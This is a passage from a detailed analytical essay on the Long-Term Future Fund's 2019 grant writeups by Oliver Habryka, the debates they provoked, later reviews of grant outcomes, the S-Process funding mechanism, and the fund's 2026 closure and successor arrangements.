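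Habryka wrote that he was unlikely to recommend another six months of funding for Lee without a fairly exciting new project, and that she should aim to do work valuable enough for organisations to pay for it themselves. Given that warning, "sinecure" is too strong a word for a single grant. But the careful critic had found a weakness in his case. Habryka favoured people working on burnout among staff at these organisations, though he doubted that anyone could prevent it. His case therefore rested more on supporting Lee than on what her project would achieve, and a stranger with the same plan would have found it much harder to get funded.

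Other readers agreed that people in Lee's position needed support but proposed different ways to provide it. One thought the money should come from another fund. Another suggested the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which housed people working on EA projects for about $7,500 per person a year. That commenter also imagined a shared insurance scheme, so that each person wouldn't have to keep savings they might never use. Others answered that people might take advantage of a free safety net.

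### What CEA did with the two grants

The grants to Yagudin and Lee account for the whole $48,000 gap between what the committee recommended and the official total. CEA refused only Lee's grant, but the Long-Term Future Fund's payout page lists both as recommendations that CEA did not approve, which makes it sound as if CEA refused both. Private donors paid for both projects, and they funded Yagudin's HPMOR project before CEA had decided on it.

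CEA never decided whether giving out HPMOR was a good use of money, though its second reason for refusing Lee's grant, the fund's historical scope, resembled the objection that the grant belonged in a different fund. When the post went up, Habryka expected one or two grants to prove logistically impossible. The problem continued until the fund closed. In *Closing the LTFF*, a fund manager wrote in 2026 that many of the grants that most excited the managers had also created the most legal risk for CEA.

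### Is weirdness a warning?

An anonymous commenter described several grants as briefly and unflatteringly as possible, starting with "$28,000 to print hardback copies of fanfiction", and ended with "Wow". Someone else called the comment rude but useful, and argued that people whose plan looks absurd from outside should be very sure of their private reasons before going ahead.

Habryka thought the commenter was just reacting to weirdness. He considered weirdness a poor predictor of impact in either direction, and thought that how weird a project seemed depended heavily on how it was described. For example, the commenter had called Robert Miles's YouTube videos "unsuccessful" without giving any grounds. Habryka was also quite confident that how weird a project or applicant seemed to wider society was "by far the biggest predictor" of whether a major EA funder would support it. He didn't necessarily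 blame the funders, who faced complicated social pressures, but he thought the effect on EA was terrible.

The other commenter replied that a feeling of weirdness protects people from cults, manipulators and bad ideas when they can't say exactly what is wrong. The commenter accepted that the best projects will often be weird and that funders must sometimes override the feeling, but considered it some evidence of a problem. This person added that EA institutions were trying to gain status and influence in academia, and that odd grants could threaten this plan even if each was worthwhile. People who held this view, the commenter said, had trouble saying so openly because announcing the strategy makes it less effective.

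Habryka gave no figures for his claim, and outsiders could hardly test it, since funders seldom publish the applications they reject. The two positions also differ less than they seem to. Habryka said that people should notice when something strikes them as weird, and a funder who notices this can check more carefully. With HPMOR, the obvious thing to check was the team, which Habryka admitted he knew little about.

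### Feedback to applicants

Habryka also offered public feedback to unsuccessful applicants who asked for it in the thread, and promised direct feedback to about seven people for whom he thought it would be especially valuable. He published some of these replies with the applicants' permission.

His reply to the EA Hotel is the best example of what this could achieve. He liked the hotel as a cheap safety net for people taking risks, and thought the community should reward someone for acting on its long-standing interest in a low-cost hub. But he worried that:

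- its founders had been too eager for press coverage, which would advertise free resources to people with no real interest in EA;
- young, dedicated guests might be easy targets for someone seeking influence over them;
- frustrated people living together in Blackpool might drift into conflict with the rest of the community;
- nobody seemed keen to take charge of the day-to-day running.

The founder, Greg, answered that the hotel had never sought press coverage. *The Economist* had approached them, and he learned of the article three days before it went to press, while on holiday. A reporter from *The Times* then arrived at the door with a photographer when he was expecting a phone call. Since that article the hotel had turned down about 20 requests. Habryka added a note that he now considered his point mostly false, though he still thought something had gone wrong in this area.

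Greg also said that guests were 28 on average and that most kept up with the wider movement online, which made isolation less likely. But he acknowledged that people seeking influence were a risk and that he didn't want to run the hotel long-term. Habryka favoured paying for another year, but was much less sure about buying the building next door. Without the public exchange, the mistake about the press might have continued to count against the hotel.

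Disagreements over other applications were about priorities, and facts alone couldn't settle them. ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, wanted to work on the loss of electricity and industry. Habryka objected that ALLFED assumed food shortages were the main problem in a collapse without first studying collapse more broadly. ALLFED answered that if the world has enough stored food to keep a tenth of its people alive for five years, sharing it equally would feed everyone for six months, and then everyone would starve. This calculation shows how a disaster could kill nearly everyone, but not how likely that is.

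Jeffrey Ladish proposed a five-month study of whether a project could help civilisation rebuild after a collapse. Habryka listed what would change his mind, such as a good reason to think that losing less than 90% of the population would lead to total collapse. Ladish later reported that, after a couple of months of research, he had concluded that several kinds of collapse were plausible, that recovery would probably take decades to a couple of hundred years, and that governments were best placed to help. Since he lacked the skills and resources for a project on that scale, he moved on to other risks.

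Habryka had recommended the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, but not strongly. He thought the institute wrote mainly for policymakers and did little to clear up the field's basic confusions. Its representative, Seth, replied that it also wrote for researchers and people in EA, and that the nuclear war paper Habryka had in mind was aimed at policymakers partly because its sponsor wanted that. Seth suggested that outside experts review applications on subjects the fund's managers didn't know well. Habryka explained that his was only one of five votes. He had already read two of the broader papers Seth recommended and found them less useful than the nuclear war paper.

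Habryka didn't always have time for all this. The applicant who proposed a $12,375 database of people working on existential risk asked for feedback and was promised a reply several times, the last time for around the next round of grants.

### The price of openness

One of the first commenters called the report more transparent and informative than a typical one from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for detailed research, but warned that making Habryka defend every writeup against petty or rude objections would discourage anyone from publishing another like it. A second compared the critics to a parent who complains that a grown child never calls whenever the child phones. This commenter predicted that fewer people would agree to become grantmakers, fewer still would publish their reasons, and even fewer would discuss them. Grantees might also refuse to let the fund describe them.

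A prospective applicant disagreed, saying that grantmakers can't improve without criticism and should welcome it even when it's unfair. Habryka was closer to this view than his defenders were. He wanted people to feel free to post their gut reactions, because a sound criticism can be hard to turn into a policy proposal. He later explained that he meant reactions clearly presented as the person's own, without jumping straight to a judgement. Someone proposed paying managers to answer questions, but he doubted it would make much difference to him. Once the thread had calmed down, he said he was quite happy with how it had gone.

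Habryka wrote at length again that August, so the criticism in April evidently didn't put him off at once. His writeups were shorter in the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2019 report. He blamed a heavier workload than usual, including internal restructuring, discussions of the fund's scope and fundraising, and planned to publish fuller explanations within a few weeks. The report had only two short paragraphs on a $43,000 grant to Vojtěch Kovařík, a mathematician moving into AI safety, though the grant was one and a half times the size of the one for HPMOR. Readers learned that an FHI researcher thought Kovařík had done well as an intern there, but not whether Habryka had any doubts.

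Habryka had still not published the fuller explanations by the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2020 report. He wrote that the pandemic had upset his plans, and that he was cutting back his work for the fund because he had become less excited about how much good it could do at the margin. He said he had several reasons for this and hoped to explain them at some point. He didn't mention hostile comments. He gave about a 40% chance that he would write longer explanations for that round or the next.

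## What the grants achieved and what followed

In 2019, the fund looked back at a grant mainly when its recipient applied again, which misses some successes and some failures. A researcher who uses six months of funding well and then gets a job has no reason to reapply, and neither does one who gives up after six weeks. When recipients do reapply, the committee has already funded them once and may be reluctant to discover that it made a mistake.

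### Sempere's review

In June 2021 Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what had become of everyone from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 in the second of these, suggested the project. Sempere ran a quick search for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, contacted few people, and skipped five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest. That left 23 grants from the two rounds:

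| Outcome | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40% and found it a little disappointing, though perhaps about right for a fund meant to take risks. The figures in the table are slightly higher, with grants that met or beat expectations making up 48% of the list and 41% of the money.

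The share of grants that met expectations ranges from 48%, if all six grants with very little information failed, to 74%, if all six went well. Those six also received the most money. Sempere first assumed that a lack of information meant failure, but after following up on some grants, he concluded that a few people had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Counting successes is also an odd way to judge a fund like this. Habryka expected a few projects to do far more good than the rest. If he was right, one grant could matter more than the other 22 together, but it would still count as a single success in the table.

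The bigger gap is that Sempere had nothing to compare the grantees with. To judge whether the committee chose well, one would want to know what happened to the applicants it rejected, especially those it nearly funded. The committee could have identified these near misses easily, since it had scored the April 2019 applications. If they did as well as the grantees without the money, the grants achieved little, however successful the grantees were.

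Sempere noticed that people with experience of the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. This fits Habryka's habit of looking at what applicants had already made, but experienced people are also the most likely to have succeeded without a grant. Sempere also pointed out that if funders pay only those who have shown what they can do, everyone has to start by working for free.

### Miles, Kocherga and MIRI

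Sempere published only two of the individual assessments, both of grants Habryka had written up. Robert Miles's grant had the better result. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views when he received $39,000, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, though two grants of $39,000 would make it 8 cents. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the result wasn't due to the fund alone. Sempere still thought the views were cheap, but he didn't know whether they had produced any researchers or donors, which was the purpose of the funding.

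The other assessment was of Kocherga, a Moscow community centre for rationalists and effective altruists. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, received $50,000. Matyuhin said the grant kept Kocherga running until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events and 100 to 120 registrations a week. He had felt somewhat burnt out but was becoming more hopeful. Sempere rated the grant "as successful as expected", while noting that the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as three years earlier. Keeping Kocherga going was a real result, though a modest one if the hope was that it would grow into something more important. Habryka would find it hard to make the same grant now. He warns applicants to his current funding platform that sending money to Russia is close to impossible.

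Sempere kept the other assessments private, partly because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and a mistaken one would be worse. Some fund managers saw them and found them at least somewhat useful. Because the assessments were kept private, the public knows the names of two grants that went well or adequately, but not of the six disappointing ones.

MIRI is still operating in 2026, and its president, Nate Soares, and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky now advise donors through Habryka's platform. These facts are weak evidence of what the 2019 grant achieved, because MIRI's finances were already solid and it would almost certainly have survived without the $50,000.

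### Would someone else have paid?

One commenter on the April 2019 round counted 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150, as projects that would not otherwise have been funded. That sum is exactly the round's $923,150 total minus the grants to CFAR, MIRI and Ought, a nonprofit working on AI alignment. The count therefore assumes, without showing, that nobody else would have made any of the grants listed under a person's name. If that assumption were right, the fund could claim credit for much of what those projects achieved.

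Four of the 20 grants, totaling $125,000, were for people who had or may have had other funding. Private donors paid for Lauren Lee's project and Yagudin's HPMOR books, and Jacob L. had turned to the fund only because of logistical problems elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund said it was splitting the cost of Lucius Caviola's $50,000 research post at Harvard with another of the EA Funds. The donors who paid for Lee's and Yagudin's projects may have done so because the committee had recommended them, so its work could have mattered even there. The list of grants doesn't show how many of the other grantees had alternatives, so the fund would have had to ask them.

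### The video game

The argument about standards of evidence came back in 2024, when a critic objected to a $100,000 LTFF grant for a video game. The critic thought people gave to EA Funds expecting analysis about as rigorous as GiveWell's. A fund manager replied that the LTFF had never worked to that standard, and apologised if anyone had given that impression. The LTFF's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was over $5 million, and the manager guessed that the difference in effort was even larger than the difference in size. There were no randomised trials to draw on, and people often couldn't tell whether a project would help or harm. The LTFF saw itself as providing seed money, so that bigger funders could take over the projects that worked.

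The manager had not led the assessment of the grant and did not recall voting on it. The reply doesn't connect Habryka with the grant either, so the dispute is better evidence about the fund than about his judgement.

The answer described the fund honestly and was clearer than what donors had heard in 2018. But the grant was two and a half times the average, which weakens the point about small grants. Defending grants as seed money also requires someone to check which projects succeeded. Another commenter saw a tension with a remark by Caleb Parikh, the fund's head, that existing funders could already support so many projects that many of those they rejected looked harmful or not very promising. It is hard to be confident about that while also saying that these projects are extremely difficult to judge.

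### The S-Process

Habryka had meanwhile helped build a different way of choosing grants. In 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit he heads and the home of LessWrong, ran a round called Lightspeed Grants, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn. Applications were supposed to take an hour or two. Lightcone's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* explained that about five evaluators would judge them. The organisers picked these evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for having networks that included applicants and their references, although critics had complained in 2019 that knowing the right people helped.

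Lightspeed used the S-Process (S for simulation), which Habryka and others had developed with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme whose main funder is also Tallinn. Each evaluator ranks projects and says how much each project should get before money goes to the next. Funders rank the evaluators in a similar way. When two evaluators want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to the money each is directing.

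Suppose a donor is considering giving two evaluators, Alice and Bob, $100,000 each to allocate. Alice would fund Alpha first and then Beta, while Bob would fund Beta first and then Gamma. Each project needs $100,000. With these budgets, Alice funds Alpha, Bob funds Beta, and Gamma gets nothing. If each budget is $150,000 instead, Alice has $50,000 left after funding Alpha, so she and Bob each pay for half of Beta, and Bob can spend his remaining $100,000 on Gamma. The donor learns before committing any money that the extra $100,000 would fund Gamma, even though half of it would go to Alice, who didn't list Gamma.

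Funders share costs by the same rule. Habryka gives an example in his launch post for Lightcone Commons, his current platform. One funder wants a project to get up to $100,000, and another wants it to get up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. If the first funder is giving away $3 million in the round and the second $1 million, the first pays $75,000 of the shared part and the second pays $25,000. The second funder also pays the extra $50,000, so each pays $75,000 in total.

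This fixes what Habryka disliked about the scores in 2019. An evaluator's favourite project can now get money even if every other evaluator ignores it, as long as some funder trusts that evaluator.

The system also gives Bob a reason to leave Beta off his list, hope that Alice pays for it, and save his money for Gamma. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who works on the funding platform Manifund, Habryka said this is one reason funders should decide last, after checking the evaluators' reasoning for signs of gaming. Such checking is a fair amount of work for funders who came to the platform because they were short of time. Habryka advises funders who don't already trust an evaluator to set aside about ten hours.

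### Why Habryka wanted another funder

The conversation with Chen is also the best recent account of what Habryka thinks is wrong with philanthropy, which he called "one of the most cursed games in existence". In his view, a rich person has to give a fortune to someone else to spend on projects whose results are hard to see, and usually ends up relying on an old friend because nobody else seems safe.

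Habryka thought GiveWell had found a good answer by letting donors follow its reasoning, and that this helped it earn the trust of Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. He was much less happy with Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which he said rarely publishes writeups that outsiders can check. He also doubted that Longview, which advises large donors, could escape the pressure to recommend grants that merely sound good. He now partly competes with these organisations, and he offered little evidence for these opinions that others could test.

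Habryka complained that SFF had blocked quick advance payments, called speculation grants, to advocacy organisations, about 25 of which had been expecting money. He guessed that this held up between $3 million and $10 million. He also objected that SFF made every evaluator read every application. When he repeated a version of this objection in his launch post, someone familiar with SFF's process replied that evaluators only had to skim the applications, and he changed the wording.

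Habryka thinks nobody should be a professional grantmaker, because people who only give money away lose touch with the work they fund. He thinks funders should spend most of their time doing something else. The LTFF's committee members did so in 2019, and they had too little time to properly check applicants they didn't know. Habryka knows this drawback well. Paying evaluators may help, but it won't give busy researchers more time.

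### Lightcone Commons

Habryka told Chen that $10 million would be a good size for a first round. By the time he launched Lightcone Commons in the summer of 2026, he expected $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it, Moskovitz about $5 million, and the LTFF and the ARM Fund (another AI safety fund, which Parikh also manages) about $2 million each. The evaluators included Habryka, Parikh, Soares and Yudkowsky.

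Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000, and Habryka estimates that a first round takes at least 60 to 80 hours of work. The LTFF managers of 2019 did this work unpaid. Nobody on the platform can veto another funder's grant, although Lightcone may refuse to handle the payment.

Outsiders will see less of the reasoning than they did in April 2019. Habryka encourages evaluators to explain their choices but doesn't require it. They can share an explanation with everyone on the platform except the applicants. Funders may well get better arguments this way, since evaluators can be blunter in private. But the founder of the EA Hotel corrected Habryka's mistake about press coverage because he could read it. On the Commons, a similar mistake could go uncorrected unless another evaluator knew better.

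The platform does provide some review of past grants. Funders can give selected people a budget for immediate grants, and if the next round funds the same project, money from that round first repays the budget. Habryka suggests giving more to people whose early grants turn out well. With a round every three months, though, "turn out well" may often mean only that other evaluators also like the project.

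Some funders are trying to reward finished work instead, which at least lets them read the research before paying for it. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in prizes for research on AI systems that accept correction, after $27,000 in July. Harms also planned small grants through Lightcone Commons.

By the autumn the first round was over. Lightcone Commons' home page, *The commons without the tragedy*, announced that the grants had been decided and invited visitors to read a report on them. It will be a year or two before anyone can say much about what those grants achieved.

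### Closing the fund

The LTFF closed while that first round was under way. In the August announcement from EA Funds, one of the managers gave personal reasons for stopping. Many other funders now supported AI safety, whereas few had in 2017. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Habryka's new platform. The manager was also tired of fitting grants around CEA's legal and reputational worries, though they accepted that CEA's caution was reasonable.

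The managers chose not to hand the fund's name to a new team because they thought its track record depended mostly on particular people's judgement. That seems right, and it makes the lack of follow-up a greater loss. Donors deciding whether to trust Habryka or Parikh as an evaluator would like to know how each one's earlier grants turned out, but Sempere's public totals don't distinguish between managers.

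The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and the Commons round, and gave about $0.9 million to a successor at EA Funds. Habryka listed the LTFF's contribution to the Commons as about $2 million, which would leave about $800,000 for grants made in the usual way.

Habryka sat on the fund that was sending about $2 million to a platform he had founded, where he would help decide how to spend it. Lightcone waived its fees on the money, which at 5% would have been about $100,000. A reader welcomed the waiver but was more concerned that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, which could bias the choices. The reader thought this was unavoidable, and acceptable if everyone admitted it.

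The objection is a good one, and a new platform also gains from having a well-known fund take part, even if it earns no fee. In the managers' defence, donors had given to the LTFF because they trusted the managers, and the arrangement let them keep choosing the grants. In 2019 the committee had at least told the public when a conflicted vote affected a grant. A similar disclosure rule for the LTFF's last $2 million would answer most of the reader's worry.

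### The successor, and signs of influence

The new fund is called the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds gave it a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and planned to hire a second grantmaker, which is close to the opposite of what Habryka recommends. It will mostly make grants below $150,000 for new projects on AI safety and governance, and anyone can apply at any time. The LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million over its life, an average of about $43,000, so the new fund will probably back somewhat larger projects. It has also promised quarterly reports with a selection of writeups, the first before the end of 2026.

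EA Funds doesn't describe those writeups as a legacy of Habryka's, though they may look like one. It credits the LTFF with finding small, early and speculative projects. CEA had also planned detailed writeups in 2018, before Habryka had published any, and Habryka points to GiveWell as the model of a funder that shows its reasoning. He did help to build the S-Process, which shows that he kept working on the problems he had met at the fund, but it isn't evidence of whether other people learned from his writeups.

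Former grantees have also become funders. Ought received $50,000 in April 2019 on Matt Wage's recommendation. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* shows that Ought now sponsors a fund that people can apply to through the Commons. This connects the organisations, but again it isn't evidence that anyone copied a way of judging grants.

The most direct link comes from an anonymous grantmaker on the Commons, who wrote in 2026 that they weren't worried about projects looking weird to outsiders. As an example, they sided with the people who had paid $28,000 for copies of HPMOR at the olympiads seven years earlier, against those who thought it looked bad. They also preferred to fund people they had already seen do good work over people with good applications, much as Habryka had with Alex Turner. But they didn't say they got this preference from him, and someone who knows a small field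 well could easily arrive at it alone.
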